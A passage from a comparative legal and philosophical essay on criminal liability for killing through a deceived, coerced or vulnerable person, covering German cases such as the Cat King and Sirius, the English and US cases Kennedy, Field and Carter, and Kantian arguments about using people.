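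Kretschmer's own analysis shows that this last argument fails on the facts of the case. In German law an intentional killing is murder if, for example, the killer acts treacherously or from base motives. R had acted treacherously by attacking an unsuspecting woman from behind, but the evidence did not show that H and P had intended this. If they had been accessories, their own hatred and jealousy would not have counted under the BGH's rules, and they would have been guilty only of abetting manslaughter. As perpetrators, they were guilty of attempted murder because of their own base motives.

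The argument from domination is more serious, but it conflates guilt with control. R's guilt depends on what he could have done to correct his mistake, while H and P's control over him depends on what they did to him and how well it worked.

One of Kretschmer's examples supports the court here, although he uses it for another purpose. Suppose the Cat King had demanded that R destroy a painting. German law allows people to damage property to save lives, so on the court's reasoning R would have believed in facts that made his act lawful. He would have been innocent, and H and P would have been ordinary perpetrators through him. Kretschmer thinks acquitting R in this example would be absurd and concludes that the law should ignore superstitious mistakes altogether. But if we accept the court's treatment of the mistake, it would be strange to say that H and P controlled R when they wanted a painting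 destroyed but not when they used the same lie to have a woman killed.

A defender of the responsibility principle could answer that the demand for a life gave R a much stronger reason to refuse, and that he plainly felt it. The judgment is weakest here, because the court assumed that R did not know he was doing wrong, yet on the facts he recognised the killing as murder and his conscience troubled him. The two can be reconciled only if H and P had convinced him that the ordinary prohibition did not bind the three of them. If they had merely given him a powerful reason to break it, he was like the husband who beats up his wife's supposed lover, and they were abettors.

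The court was probably right about H and P, who had repeatedly told R that the prohibition did not apply. Koch, who supports the decision, says that the law's values no longer reached R. This describes well what a liar must achieve before a guilty person becomes his instrument, and it keeps the exception narrow, as Küpper thinks it should be. If an adviser works on a carer for weeks and wears her down until she gives a dose that she knows to be wrong, he is probably her abettor in German law. If he instead convinces her that the usual rules do not apply to this patient and that giving the dose is her duty, his position is much closer to that of H and P.

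In 1994 the BGH accepted control through an organisation, which does not depend on any mistake by the direct actor. It held that members of East Germany's National Defence Council, who were responsible for the orders under which border guards shot people trying to escape, had killed through the guards, even if the guards were fully responsible themselves. Roxin had proposed this form of control in 1963 with the Nazi state in mind. An abettor has to win over a particular person and hope that he acts, whereas the head of such an organisation can replace anyone who refuses. Peru's Supreme Court drew on Roxin's theory when it convicted the former president Alberto Fujimori in 2009. Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, also covers committing a crime through another person "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". The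 BGH also applies the theory to businesses. Kretschmer and most other scholars object, because a lawful company's employees can refuse a criminal instruction and employment law protects them if they do.

### The uncle and the eleven-year-old

If a guilty person can be an instrument, the question arises whether a person who cannot be guilty always is one. The BGH (2023) answered it in case 5 StR 200/23, decided on 13 September.

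In April 2018 a woman fled with her children to a women's refuge because she feared another sexual assault by her brother-in-law. A few days later her eleven-year-old son left the refuge to visit his father for some weeks. The brother-in-law took the boy for a drive and told him to kill his mother after he went back, using a sharp kitchen knife while she was asleep. The uncle showed him a video of a stabbing and promised him sweets, a motorcycle and the return of some toys. He also explained that nobody could punish a boy that young, but that he himself would go to prison if he did it. The boy pretended to agree because he feared he would otherwise not see his mother again. When he rejoined her in July, he immediately told her what his uncle had said.

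Under section 19 of the code, a child under fourteen acts without guilt. The regional court in Kiel convicted the uncle of attempted murder through the boy. Many scholars would have agreed, since they hold that a person who instigates a child's crime is always a perpetrator. Koch had taken this position in 2008 for the sake of legal certainty. The BGH rejected this view and changed the conviction to attempted abetting of murder.

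The court argued mainly that section 19 lays down a legal presumption based on age, regardless of what a particular child understands, whereas control over the act is a question of fact. The court also relied on history. Until 1943, a person could be an accessory under German law only if the principal's act was punishable. The government relaxed that requirement because people who took part in the crimes of the insane might otherwise go free. Relaxing it for abettors would have been unnecessary if everyone who instigated a guiltless person had already been a perpetrator.

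The court accepted that a child's immaturity will nearly always give the instigator control, but this case was an exception. Because the boy had never tried to carry out the plan, the court had to judge the plan as the uncle imagined it. The uncle had not doubted that the boy could see how wrong it was to kill his mother. He had not disguised the wrong, and had even made it plain by mentioning prison. He had spent only a short time with the boy, left the timing and details to him, and expected the killing to happen in a refuge whose location the uncle did not know.

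Leaving the details to someone else cannot be decisive, because H and P left the exact manner of the killing to R, according to FU Berlin's account. But they had spent a long time building up his delusion and had given him a short deadline. If a child of nine carried out such a plan, an English court would probably reach a different result, because it would have to treat the instigator as the principal.

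Sinn (2024), in *BGH, Beschl. v. 13.9.2023 − 5 StR 200/23*, notes that the BGH had never decided the point before, and Bode (2024) considers its reasoning new and open to criticism. Eisele (2024), in *Strafrecht AT*, supports judging each child individually. He would usually treat a six-year-old as an instrument, but not always a thirteen-year-old. He also thinks one can doubt whether this boy fully understood what his uncle was asking of him. That doubt is reasonable, because a child can know that killing is wrong and still find it hard to resist an adult relative.

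Eisele also suggests a practical motive for the decision. An attempt to commit a crime through another usually begins when the person behind has finished influencing the direct actor and expects him to act soon. The uncle did not know when the boy would act, so he had not yet attempted murder through him. Section 30 separately punishes attempts to induce someone to commit a serious crime, but on the prevailing view it covers only would-be abettors. If the court had treated the uncle as a would-be perpetrator, he would have escaped punishment for the plan altogether. This may have influenced the judges, but their argument about section 19 does not depend on it. The uncle had told the boy exactly what he wanted him to do and had not tried to pass it off as innocent.

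## The Sirius case and victims turned against themselves

In the Cat King case and the case of the eleven-year-old, the intended victim was a third person. A liar can also trick someone into harming himself, and German lawyers then call the victim an instrument against himself (*Werkzeug gegen sich selbst*). In the simplest example, a cook poisons a meal and an unsuspecting guest eats it. Nobody doubts that the cook has killed the guest.

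It is harder to say who did the killing when the victim knows that the act is dangerous or even fatal. H and P would have gone to prison even if the court had treated them as abettors. But suicide is not a crime in Germany, so someone who talks another person into attempting it cannot be convicted of abetting. He is either guilty of killing through the victim or not guilty of homicide at all.

### The woman who expected a new body

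According to *Sirius, Katzenkönig und Co* (Reuß 2017), the Sirius case began in the early 1970s, when a man met a woman four years younger than himself in a disco near Aalen, in southern Germany. He passed himself off as a naturopath, a lecturer and a doctor of psychology. She fell in love with him, but they remained friends and often talked on the telephone for hours about psychology and philosophy. The trial court found that he became her teacher and her adviser on all questions of life, and that she trusted him blindly.

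He first used this trust to get money. He told her that a monk he knew, who did not in fact exist, could meditate on her behalf, and that this would enable her to live on another celestial body after her death. He said the monastery would need 30,000 marks. She took out a bank loan and gave him the money, which he kept.

According to Koch, the man also told her that he came from Sirius and that she could reach a higher level of existence by leaving her body. He said a new body, that of an artist, was waiting for her in a hotel on Lake Geneva. He told her she would need money in her new life, so she should insure her old one and name him as the sole beneficiary. On 1 January 1980 she followed his instructions and survived only by chance.

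The regional court in Baden-Baden sentenced him to seven years in prison for attempted murder, fraud and other offences. On 5 July 1983 the BGH agreed that he had attempted murder through her. Erkens (2009), in *Über Wesen und Grenze mittelbarer Täterschaft*, explains that the woman knew she was doing something dangerous but did not want to die. The man had hidden from her that the act would end her life, and she thought she would go on living on earth in a better body. Her legal position was therefore the same as that of the guest with the poisoned meal, although her belief was much stranger.

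A more sceptical person would have seen through the man's story, but this was no defence, just as H and P could not rely on the fact that R could have seen through the Cat King story. In 2023, the BGH cited *Sirius* for the point that a person who exploits a victim's trust or emotional dependence cannot use it as a defence.

The decision depends on whether the woman knew she was going to die. The monk was supposed to give her a life on another celestial body after her death. If she had acted on that promise alone, she would have known that she was going to die and been wrong only about what came next. Erkens argues that people who act on a belief in an afterlife know that their earthly life has to end first. On this view, the man's guilt depended more on the promise of a new body at Lake Geneva than on the story about Sirius. That sounds arbitrary, but the alternative is unattractive because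 a court would have to decide which beliefs about the afterlife are mistaken.

### Lies that only supply a reason

Koch contrasts *Sirius* with an invented case. A doctor is having an affair with a patient's wife and wants to be rid of the husband. He falsely tells the patient that he has incurable cancer and will die in agony within weeks. The patient kills himself, as the doctor foresaw.

This patient knew he was ending his life. The doctor had lied only about the reason for doing it. If such a lie leads someone to attack another person, as with the husband who beats up his wife's supposed lover, the liar is normally an abettor. Here there is no crime to abet, so Koch concludes that the doctor goes unpunished. He argues that the doctor did not control what happened, because a fatal diagnosis does not inevitably, or even usually, lead to suicide. This is not a strong argument, since few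 people would have believed in the hotel on Lake Geneva either. Koch himself is uneasy about the result and suggests a new offence of promoting someone's suicide for selfish reasons.

The BGH dealt with a real lie of this sort in December 1985. A woman had been having an affair for most of her marriage. Her husband knew about it and had become depressed, but he loved her and would not leave. She decided to get rid of him. One evening she suggested that after all this grief they should die together, and pressed him to do it at once. He agreed, saying that they would then stay together for ever. He realised too late that she did not intend to follow him, and he died that night.

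The regional court in Braunschweig convicted her of murder through her husband because she had pretended she would die too. The BGH upheld the conviction but left open whether this lie would have been enough. It relied instead on how she had managed the evening. She had chosen a time when he was especially low, carried out her plan within a few hours, given him no chance to think it over calmly, and determined everything important that followed.

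Erkens would have acquitted her. He doubts that anyone kills himself just because someone else says she will too, and he asks how the husband could have believed her so easily when he knew about the affair. Her lie may have decided the matter or only prompted him to do something he had long been considering. Erkens also objects that the court's list of circumstances is fragile, because the conviction would probably have failed if she had not pressed him to act at once. That criticism of the court's reasons is fair, but if it is so hard to know how much a lie influenced the victim, it makes sense to look at what else the liar did.

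### Eight hours on the telephone

The case that the BGH (2023) decided on 25 October, 4 StR 81/23, involved no lie about death and no false reason for wanting it. The defendant had no money and looked online for wealthy older men. In 2009 he befriended a man about thirty years older who suffered from severe depression, hid from those around him that he was gay, and hoped for a lasting partnership. Over the years the older man spent most of his fortune on the defendant and made him his sole heir. The money was almost gone by the summer of 2021, when they moved into a flat together in northern Germany.

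From January 2022 at the latest, the defendant tyrannised the older man. He insulted and hit him, told him that he was a burden, forbade him to contact his relatives in Switzerland and monitored his phone. When the older man tried to leave, the defendant held him back by force. The older man, now 77, became severely depressed again, and the defendant recognised this.

On 22 February the defendant telephoned the man from a holiday flat about 60 kilometres away and pressured him for more than eight hours. He humiliated him, told him he did not want to continue the relationship, and repeatedly asked him why he did not kill himself. By about six in the evening the man was trembling and begging him to stop. When a neighbour came round, the defendant told her that the man was gay. Later he ordered the man to write a confidentiality statement by three in the morning, and threatened to come back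 and knock his teeth out if he did not. The last call ended at 2.37. The trial court found that by then the man saw suicide as the only way out. He attempted it soon afterwards and survived. The defendant believed the man was dead and called the police to keep up the appearance of a devoted friend.

The regional court in Paderborn convicted the defendant of attempted manslaughter committed through the victim himself and sentenced him to ten years in prison for this and several other offences. The BGH dismissed his appeal.

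### When the decision is free

The order, which draws heavily on the Federal Constitutional Court's 2020 judgment on the right to suicide, sets out what makes a decision to die free, or *freiverantwortlich*. The person must be able to understand what the decision means and to weigh the reasons for and against it. Acute mental illness, intoxication or immaturity can take away this ability. The person must also know all the facts that matter to the decision. The decision is not free if someone has used coercion, threats, deception or other improper influence that could prevent or seriously impair a considered choice in keeping with the person's self-image. Finally, the decision must have some permanence and inner firmness, so one that arises from a passing depressive mood is not free.

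The 77-year-old's decision failed this test. His depression and the defendant's pressure had together taken away his ability to judge what he was doing. He also did not have a settled wish to die, because he had only given in to the defendant.

Distress alone does not make a decision unfree. On 3 July 2019, the BGH (2019) upheld the acquittal of a Berlin family doctor who had helped a 44-year-old patient end her life. The patient had lived with severe pain since she was sixteen, and many treatments had failed. The court accepted that she was in deep despair and that this might have affected her mentally. But it required concrete circumstances showing that she could not decide freely, and it found none. She had told her friends, her mother and her son over a long period that she wished to die, and she had approached the doctor herself.

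The requirement that the person know all the facts that matter is very broad. Read literally, it covers the false cancer diagnosis and the wife's pretence, because each victim did not know something that mattered greatly to him. It could even cover true statements. An adviser who wants a sick man dead and tells him only the bleakest facts about his illness has withheld what he needs to decide. If this were the whole test, many people who had said something misleading to a desperate person would risk a homicide conviction.

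### What steering adds

The BGH therefore treats the victim's lack of freedom as necessary but not sufficient. The person behind the victim's act must also control it, which requires deliberately steering the victim. Suppose that during a quarrel a man tells his severely depressed brother that everyone would be better off without him, and then goes home. The brother may be unable to decide freely, but the man has not steered him.

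The court has no fixed rule for when influence becomes steering. It looks at how badly the victim's knowledge or will was impaired, whether several impairments reinforced one another, and how and how intensively the person behind the act influenced the victim. The defendant in the telephone case had repeatedly demanded the suicide and increased the pressure until his victim saw no way out. He also meant to determine when it would happen by ending the call when he did and setting a deadline for the statement. It did not matter to the court that he was 60 kilometres away and could not have stepped in at once.

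The court also did not think it mattered that the defendant had left the manner of the suicide to his victim. A month earlier, in the case of the eleven-year-old, it had counted it in the uncle's favour that he left the details to the boy. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the uncle let the boy go and could only hope that he would act, whereas the defendant stayed on the telephone until he could tell that the man would give in.

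The defendant threatened to hurt the man if he did not write the statement, but never threatened to hurt him if he stayed alive. The court still took the threat into account because the defendant expected it to destabilise the man further and make him readier to obey. The defendant therefore had control even though he had neither lied about what the act would do nor threatened the man to make him do it. Commonwealth v. Carter, a Massachusetts case, involved similar pressure by telephone and text message.

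The person behind need not have caused the victim's weakness. According to the BGH, it is enough that he recognises that the victim's decision is defective and uses this to bring the victim to suicide through his superior knowledge or will. The defendant had done much to cause his partner's depression, so his conviction did not depend on this rule. The rule would matter a great deal for an adviser whom people consult when they are already ill, and it bears on the allegations in Gavalas v. Google, a lawsuit over the death of a chatbot user.

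It is less clear how much steering is required. The BGH said in 2019 that merely giving someone the opportunity for suicide can amount to killing through another if the helper knows that the person cannot form a free will. This is hard to reconcile with a steering requirement, unless supplying the opportunity sometimes counts as steering. In an order of 14 August, 5 StR 520/24, which it marked for its official reports, the BGH (2025) again based control on a steering influence over events. It treated the freedom of the decision as a normative criterion, a judgment about who should bear responsibility.

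### Excuse or consent

German scholars have proposed two ways of deciding whether a person who harms himself is responsible for it. The BGH described both in 2023 but did not choose between them, because they led to the same result.

Supporters of the excuse test (*Exkulpationslösung*), including Roxin, Koch and Erkens, ask whether the criminal law would have excused the victim if he had done the same harm to somebody else in the same state of mind. If it would have, because he was a child, seriously mentally disturbed or under a grave threat, they hold that he was not responsible for harming himself either. Erkens also considers a person not responsible if he does not know that he is doing harm. In Koch's example, a butcher holds a knife to his apprentice and makes him eat something that causes him to vomit. The butcher has injured the apprentice through the apprentice's own act. If the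 butcher had only threatened to dismiss him, he would be guilty of coercion but not of causing the injury.

Supporters of the consent test (*Einwilligungslösung*) instead ask whether the victim's agreement would have been valid if somebody else had done the harm. Agreement never makes a killing lawful in Germany, but section 216 of the code contains a separate offence of killing a person at his express and earnest request, and they borrow its standard of earnestness. A request that rests on deception or an impaired will does not normally meet that standard.

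Under both tests, the woman in *Sirius* is an instrument because she did not know that she would die. The tests also don't differ on the 77-year-old, who had lost the capacity that both require, or on the Berlin patient, whose decision was free under both.

The excuse test and the consent test give different results for the false diagnosis and the pretended joint suicide. A false reason for killing somebody else is no excuse, so under the excuse test both victims acted freely and the liars go unpunished. Under the consent test, as most of its supporters understand it, neither victim validly consented, so both liars can be guilty of homicide. The tests would probably also give different results for milder pressure. Suppose the 77-year-old had still been able to decide for himself and the defendant had only threatened to leave him. Koch thinks that a man who threatens to leave his lover unless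 she kills her husband is merely her abettor, because the law expects her to withstand the threat. The excuse test would therefore treat the 77-year-old's decision as free. Under the consent test, his decision could still be invalid if he depended on the defendant and the defendant deliberately tried to wear him down.

The main argument for the consent test, as Erkens reports it, is that the law forbids attacking another person whatever the attacker's reasons, so an attacker who has been lied to about those reasons is just as bound to stop. No such prohibition protects people from themselves, so their own reasons decide whether they go ahead, and whoever gives them a false reason has steered them. Erkens replies that the harm itself is an even more certain deterrent for a person about to inflict it on himself.

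He may be right that fear of death deters people as strongly as fear of prison. But the rules on excuses exist to settle whether the law should blame someone for wronging another person. Nobody proposes to blame Koch's patient, so it is odd to make the doctor's guilt depend on whether the patient would have had an excuse.

Erkens argues more convincingly that the consent test has no clear limit. People might take their lives over false news about a football club's relegation, the economy, a spouse's affair or a relative's death, and he sees no principled way to decide which lies count. Some supporters of the test count only mistakes about the protected interest itself, here the victim's life. That gives the test a limit, but on Erkens's reading it would also excuse the wife who pretended to join her husband.

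The excuse test is also less clear than its supporters hope. Erkens accepts that a man is a perpetrator if he falsely tells his victim that he has given him an agonising poison and the victim kills himself to escape the expected pain. Koch's doctor also lied to his patient, telling him that he would die in agony from cancer, but Koch would let the doctor go unpunished. The two lies seem too alike to justify different results. The BGH made a similar criticism, observing that the test's supporters disagree about how strictly to apply it.

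The court combines a demanding standard of freedom with a separate requirement of steering, which seems better than either test alone. This approach can account for a false diagnosis without making everyone who spreads bad news guilty of homicide. Its drawback is the unpredictability that Kretschmer criticised in the Cat King decision. Erkens would prefer a new statute. Swiss law punishes anyone who, for selfish motives, induces or helps another person to commit suicide, with up to five years in prison. Under such a law, a court unsure whether the wife in the 1985 case had controlled her husband would not have to choose between convicting her of murder and acquitting her.

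## Kennedy and Carter: informed choice and pressure by words

In R v Kennedy (No 2) (2007), the House of Lords adopted a simpler rule than the BGH's. According to *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a note on the decision, a man told Simon Kennedy he wanted "a bit to make him sleep". Kennedy warned him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a syringe of heroin and gave it to him. The man injected himself, handed back the syringe and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter.

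The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction but certified a general question for the House of Lords: when is someone who has been involved in supplying a class A drug (the most strictly controlled kind) guilty of manslaughter if the recipient freely and voluntarily takes it and dies? The House of Lords answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never" (quoted by the Court of Appeal in *R v. Benjamin Field*, 2026).

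The prosecution had to show that Kennedy had committed a crime that caused the death. Supplying heroin was a crime, but it hurt nobody until somebody took the drug. The prosecution relied on an 1861 statute against administering a noxious substance to another person or causing them to take it. The Court of Appeal had thought that handing over the syringe and using it could be one joint act. The House of Lords disagreed, because the man had injected himself. It also overruled an earlier decision against a defendant who had physically helped a user inject.

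The remaining question was whether Kennedy had caused the man to take the drug. Lord Bingham, who delivered the opinion, said that the criminal law generally assumes free will, so that "informed adults of sound mind are treated as autonomous beings". He allowed exceptions for the young, the vulnerable and people not fully responsible for their actions, and for duress, necessity, deception and mistake, but nobody had argued that any of them applied. He also quoted Williams, who had written that one person may urge another to do something, and even call it a duty, without causing the other to do it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. Kennedy could not be an accessory either, because the man had committed no crime by injecting himself.

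*Kennedy* strongly protects people who only supply information. Kennedy had illegally supplied a dangerous drug, ready for use, and the law did not treat even that as causing the death. Someone who correctly tells a capable adult what a drug does has contributed less. The protection is weaker when the person who asks goes on to harm somebody else, as with the carer who wants her patient dead, because she commits a crime and the adviser may be an accessory to it.

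### Whisky from a false friend

*Kennedy* did not settle how much a person must know to be fully informed. Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher of 69, knew that he was drinking whisky but not that the man who had given it to him wanted him dead.

Benjamin Field pretended to love Farquhar, moved into his house, secretly drugged him for months and persuaded him to change his will. Farquhar died in October 2015, probably from whisky combined with a prescribed sedative. There was no direct evidence of how he came to take the sedative. The trial judge told the jury that giving Farquhar the whisky could be a cause of his death even if he agreed to drink it, unless he knew that Field meant it to kill him. The jury convicted Field of murder in 2019.

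The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021. It compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a companion has promised to help him if he gets into difficulty, when the companion secretly intends to let him drown. Farquhar thought he was drinking with someone who would look after him, so in the court's view Field's hidden purpose changed the nature of what Farquhar was doing.

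In April 2026 a different panel of the court quashed the conviction. The swimmer goes in because of the promise, but there was no evidence that Farquhar had considered what Field would do if he fell ill. Farquhar often drank whisky and did not believe it put him in danger. The Court of Appeal accepted that Field had ruthlessly deceived him, but the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the deception led him to drink. The court saw no material legal difference between supplying the whisky and supplying the heroin in Kennedy.

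The prosecution appealed. The UK Supreme Court's page on the appeal, *R v Field* (2026), lists whether to reconsider *Kennedy* among the issues. The court dismissed the appeal on 2 December 2026, and Field will face a retrial. In *Benjamin Field*, Rhodes (2026) reports Lord Leggatt's view that someone who freely chooses to drink or take drugs has, in law, made an informed decision. He is very unlikely to have meant this to include someone who does not know what is in the drink. The Court of Appeal had said that if Field had secretly given Farquhar the sedative, intending him to drink and die, this would be straightforwardly murder, because the sedative made the whisky far more dangerous than Farquhar knew.

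The distinction between a hidden motive and a hidden danger seems sound. If Farquhar had learned that Field hated him, he would have known no more about whisky. But the distinction is harder to apply to an adviser, because the person who consults him relies on him to mention the dangers. The adviser who tells the carer only selected truths has a hidden motive, which on the reasoning in *Field* would not by itself make her decision uninformed. But he also conceals what the dose will do by leaving out that her patient lacks the tolerance other patients had built up. She is closer to the weak swimmer than to Farquhar, because her decision relies on what she thinks the adviser is doing for her.

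### Choices made under strain

A person can know the danger of an act and still not choose it freely. In R v Rebelo, a man sold DNP, a poisonous chemical that some people take to lose weight, to a young woman with an eating disorder, and she died after taking it. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for gross negligence manslaughter in 2021. If her decision had been, or might have been, fully free, voluntary and informed, he would only have "set the scene" for it. The jury had to judge whether it was.

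This is hard to reconcile with *Kennedy*, since addiction can also impair a heroin user's choice. The prosecution in *Kennedy* had not argued that the dead man was vulnerable, so the Lords did not have to decide how vulnerable a person must be for his choice not to count as free. A seller or adviser who knows that the other person is ill therefore cannot safely rely on *Kennedy*.

R v Wallace, the case of the man who asked for euthanasia after an acid attack, concerned a choice made under extreme suffering. The Court of Appeal's *Wallace, R v* (2018) records that two judges had disagreed about the murder charge. The first refused to dismiss it. He compared the victim to a man who throws himself off a cliff to escape the pain after an attacker sets him on fire. The trial judge withdrew the charge from the jury on the ground that the request for euthanasia and the doctors' response were free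 and voluntary.

The Court of Appeal reinstated the charge. Albion Chambers' *Adam Vaitilingam QC secures conviction in groundbreaking case* explains that a jury could convict if the attack was a significant and still operating cause of death, and if a reasonable person could have foreseen at the time of the attack that it might lead the victim to end his own life. The jury acquitted Wallace on that charge. In the sentencing remarks, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Wallace* (2018), the judge told her that her punishment was for the victim's injuries and fifteen months of suffering, not for his decision to die.

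The criminal lawyers Andrew Simester and Bob Sullivan criticised the Court of Appeal's decision in *Wallace* for departing from *Kennedy*. They would clearly be right if foreseeability were enough to make Wallace liable, because Kennedy foresaw that the man he supplied would take the heroin and even warned him that he might not wake up. The decision is easier to defend on the narrower ground that Wallace had committed a violent crime that left her victim to choose between unbearable suffering and death. Merely telling someone something true does not usually leave him with so terrible a choice, so the decision does little to extend the liability of advisers.

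### The telephone call to Conrad Roy

Commonwealth v. Carter, the Massachusetts case, involved neither a drug nor an injury. Michelle Carter, seventeen, and Conrad Roy, eighteen, had a relationship mostly by text message. Roy suffered from depression and had attempted suicide before, but each time he had stopped or sought help. Carter had at times urged him to get treatment, but in the weeks before his death in July 2014 she encouraged him to kill himself, discussed his plans with him and reproached him for putting it off.

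On the night he died, Roy began a suicide attempt in his truck, became frightened and got out. Carter was on the phone with him and told him to get back in. He did, and she listened while he died. She did not call for help or tell him to get out. Nobody recorded the call, so the evidence of what she said came mainly from a message she sent to a friend two months later.

Massachusetts had no specific offence of encouraging suicide, so prosecutors charged Carter with involuntary manslaughter, which in that state requires wanton or reckless conduct that causes a death. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2016), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, allowed the prosecution to go ahead. It held that words could be enough and that she did not have to be physically present.

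Judge Lawrence Moniz tried Carter without a jury and convicted her in 2017. In his view, Roy had prepared his own death but broke the "chain of self-causation" when he got out of the truck, and Carter then caused his death by telling him to get back in. He also found that she had helped put Roy in danger, so she had a duty to help him, which she ignored. He did not base the conviction on the weeks of earlier messages. He sentenced her to two and a half years, with fifteen months to serve and the rest suspended.

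In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court unanimously upheld the conviction and restated its earlier conclusion that there was probable cause to find that the "coercive quality" of Carter's words had overwhelmed Roy's will. He had left the truck because he was afraid to die, and the court thought her pressure had overcome that fear. WBUR's *High Court Upholds Texting Suicide Manslaughter Conviction* (2019) quotes Justice Scott Kafker's comment that afterwards "she did absolutely nothing to help him".

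The failure to help would matter in England too. In *R v Evans* (2009), the Court of Appeal upheld the manslaughter conviction of a woman who gave her half-sister heroin, saw that she had overdosed and did not call for help. *Kennedy* did not prevent the conviction, because it rested on what the woman failed to do after her half-sister took the drug. On this reasoning, an adviser whose answer helped put someone in danger might acquire a duty to act once he knows about the danger.

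### Less freedom or a looser rule

Roy's choice was probably less free than that of Kennedy's customer, who had asked for the heroin and never wavered, as far as anyone knew. Roy was depressed and barely an adult, and he had just shown that he did not want to go through with the suicide. Under the German test, a decision to die must have some inner firmness, which his had lacked minutes before. Lord Bingham's exception for the vulnerable could cover someone in his condition.

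But Carter did not threaten or deceive Roy, and he could have ended the call. The trial judge did not find him incapable of deciding for himself. On Williams's account, urging someone to act does not cause him to act, and telling Roy to get back in looks like urging. An English court would need evidence that he was too ill to decide or that her pressure had left him no real choice. A message written two months later is weak evidence of either, although the earlier texts show how hard she had pressed him.

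The Massachusetts court did not have to meet that standard, because its causal rule was already looser. In *Commonwealth v. Atencio* (1963), it had upheld the manslaughter convictions of two men who played Russian roulette with a third, who shot himself. They had encouraged one another in a joint enterprise, and the dead man's choice to take his turn did not relieve the others of liability. The House of Lords rejected a similar idea of joint action in *Kennedy*. *Kennedy* and *Carter* can therefore be reconciled on their facts but not in their reasoning. Roy's vulnerability might have justified an exception to the English rule, but the Massachusetts court never treated a victim's free and informed act as a general bar to liability.

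Guyora Binder and Luis Chiesa press this criticism in *The Puzzle of Inciting Suicide* (2019). They consider the conviction unprecedented because it treated verbal encouragement of an apparently voluntary suicide as homicide. They also point out that if Carter really killed Roy, she did so purposely, which arguably made it murder and warranted a much longer sentence.

On the first point, the court reasoned that Roy's return to the truck was not voluntary in the relevant sense, because Carter had overpowered his will. The second point is less damaging than it looks, since prosecutors may charge a lesser crime than the facts support, and Carter was seventeen. But it suggests that manslaughter was a poor fit for what she did. In England, prosecutors could have charged her under the Suicide Act 1961, which punishes intentionally encouraging or assisting suicide with up to fourteen years in prison.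 They would not have had to prove that her words caused his death.

### The free-speech objection

Carter also argued that the conviction punished her for speech protected by the First Amendment to the United States Constitution. The American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief in the case. Other people discuss suicide with friends, write about it and argue for a right to it. They may avoid the subject altogether if a court can decide afterwards that their words were too persuasive.

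The court answered that manslaughter law punishes recklessly causing death by any means and is not aimed at speech. The Constitution does not protect speech integral to criminal conduct, and Carter committed the crime with her words. The court had also said in 2016 that the case was not about people who comfort the terminally ill or support a mature, terminally ill adult who has decided to die.

Critics find this circular because suicide is not a crime, so Carter's words furthered no separate crime and had to be the crime themselves. However, Catherine Michael's crime also depended on speech, because she told her son's nurse that the laudanum was medicine, and nobody thinks freedom of speech should have protected her. The objection therefore depends largely on whether Carter's words overpowered Roy, which would resemble other ways of killing someone, or only persuaded him, which would be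 much closer to the advocacy that the First Amendment protects.

The Minnesota Supreme Court took a different approach in State v. Melchert-Dinkel (2014). The defendant had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to kill themselves, falsely promising that he would die too. The court struck down the parts of a state law that banned encouraging or advising suicide, but kept the ban on assisting it. It held that assisting could include telling a particular person how to do it.

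Carter's fault lay in the pressure she applied, whereas in Minnesota encouragement is protected and practical instruction can be a crime. The difference arises because Carter's offence was manslaughter and Minnesota's is assisting suicide. Assisting means enabling, which accurate information can do for someone who has already made up his mind. Manslaughter requires the defendant to have caused the death, which is much harder to say of someone who only answered a question.

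## Iago and Othello: using a deceived person

Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, relies on deception, whereas Carter pressed Roy hard but did not deceive him. Iago serves under Othello, a general in the Venetian army, and hates him. He persuades Othello that his wife, Desdemona, is sleeping with Cassio, the officer who got the promotion Iago wanted. When Othello demands proof, Iago uses a handkerchief that Othello had given Desdemona. Iago's wife, Emilia, picked it up and gave it to Iago without knowing why he wanted it, and he left it in Cassio's lodging. Othello asks Iago for poison, but Iago advises him to strangle Desdemona in her bed instead. Othello likes the justice of that. He smothers her the same night and learns only afterwards, from Emilia, that she was faithful.

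Emilia is an innocent helper, much like the courier with the parcel bomb. Othello is harder to classify because he knows he is killing his wife and nobody threatens him, but he kills her for a reason Iago made up. He could be Iago's tool, his fellow wrongdoer, or both.

### The lying promise

The best-known argument that a deceiver uses the person he deceives comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). In Kant's example, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, although he knows he never will. Kant's formula of humanity says that we must never treat people merely as means, but always also as ends in themselves. An honest borrower also uses the lender as a means, but the lender knows the terms and has his own reasons for accepting them. Kant argues that a lender who is lied to cannot possibly agree to what the borrower is doing to him.

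Christine Korsgaard defends the phrase "cannot possibly" in "The Right to Lie" (1986), though it sounds too strong because a generous lender might have given the money away. If the lender knows the money will not come back and hands it over anyway, he is making a gift, not accepting a false promise. A false promise works only on someone who does not know it is false. According to Korsgaard, people can assent to something only if they know what is going on, which deception prevents, and have some power over it, which coercion prevents. These two conditions are close to those Williams set for a free and informed act.

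In "Between Consenting Adults" (1985), Onora O'Neill asks whether a person had a real chance to consent or refuse. Whether he said yes matters less, because people agree to things under one description and may not know the others. Othello agreed to a great deal when he ordered Iago to find proof and promoted him for his loyalty, but he had no chance to accept or refuse Iago's actual project, which was to ruin him with a false accusation. If Iago had told him about it, the project would have failed.

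On this reading, Iago uses Othello even though Othello knows that he is killing someone. The moral idea of using a person is therefore wider than the legal idea of an innocent agent. Unlike the courier, Othello knows what he is doing, but he is wrong about why he should do it.

### Whether use explains the wrong

Derek Parfit doubted that treating someone merely as a means makes an act wrong. In *On What Matters* (2011), he imagines a gangster who regards a coffee seller as he would a vending machine. The gangster would rob the seller if it were worth the trouble, but paying is easier, so he pays. His attitude is bad, but he does nothing wrong by buying the coffee.

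Another of Parfit's cases challenges the argument from consent. Unless I lie to you, you will realise that Brown has committed a murder, and he would kill you too because you could not hide your knowledge from him. You cannot agree to my lie while it deceives you, but you would hardly want me to tell you the truth. Parfit would instead ask whether you could rationally consent to the lie if you knew the facts and had the choice.

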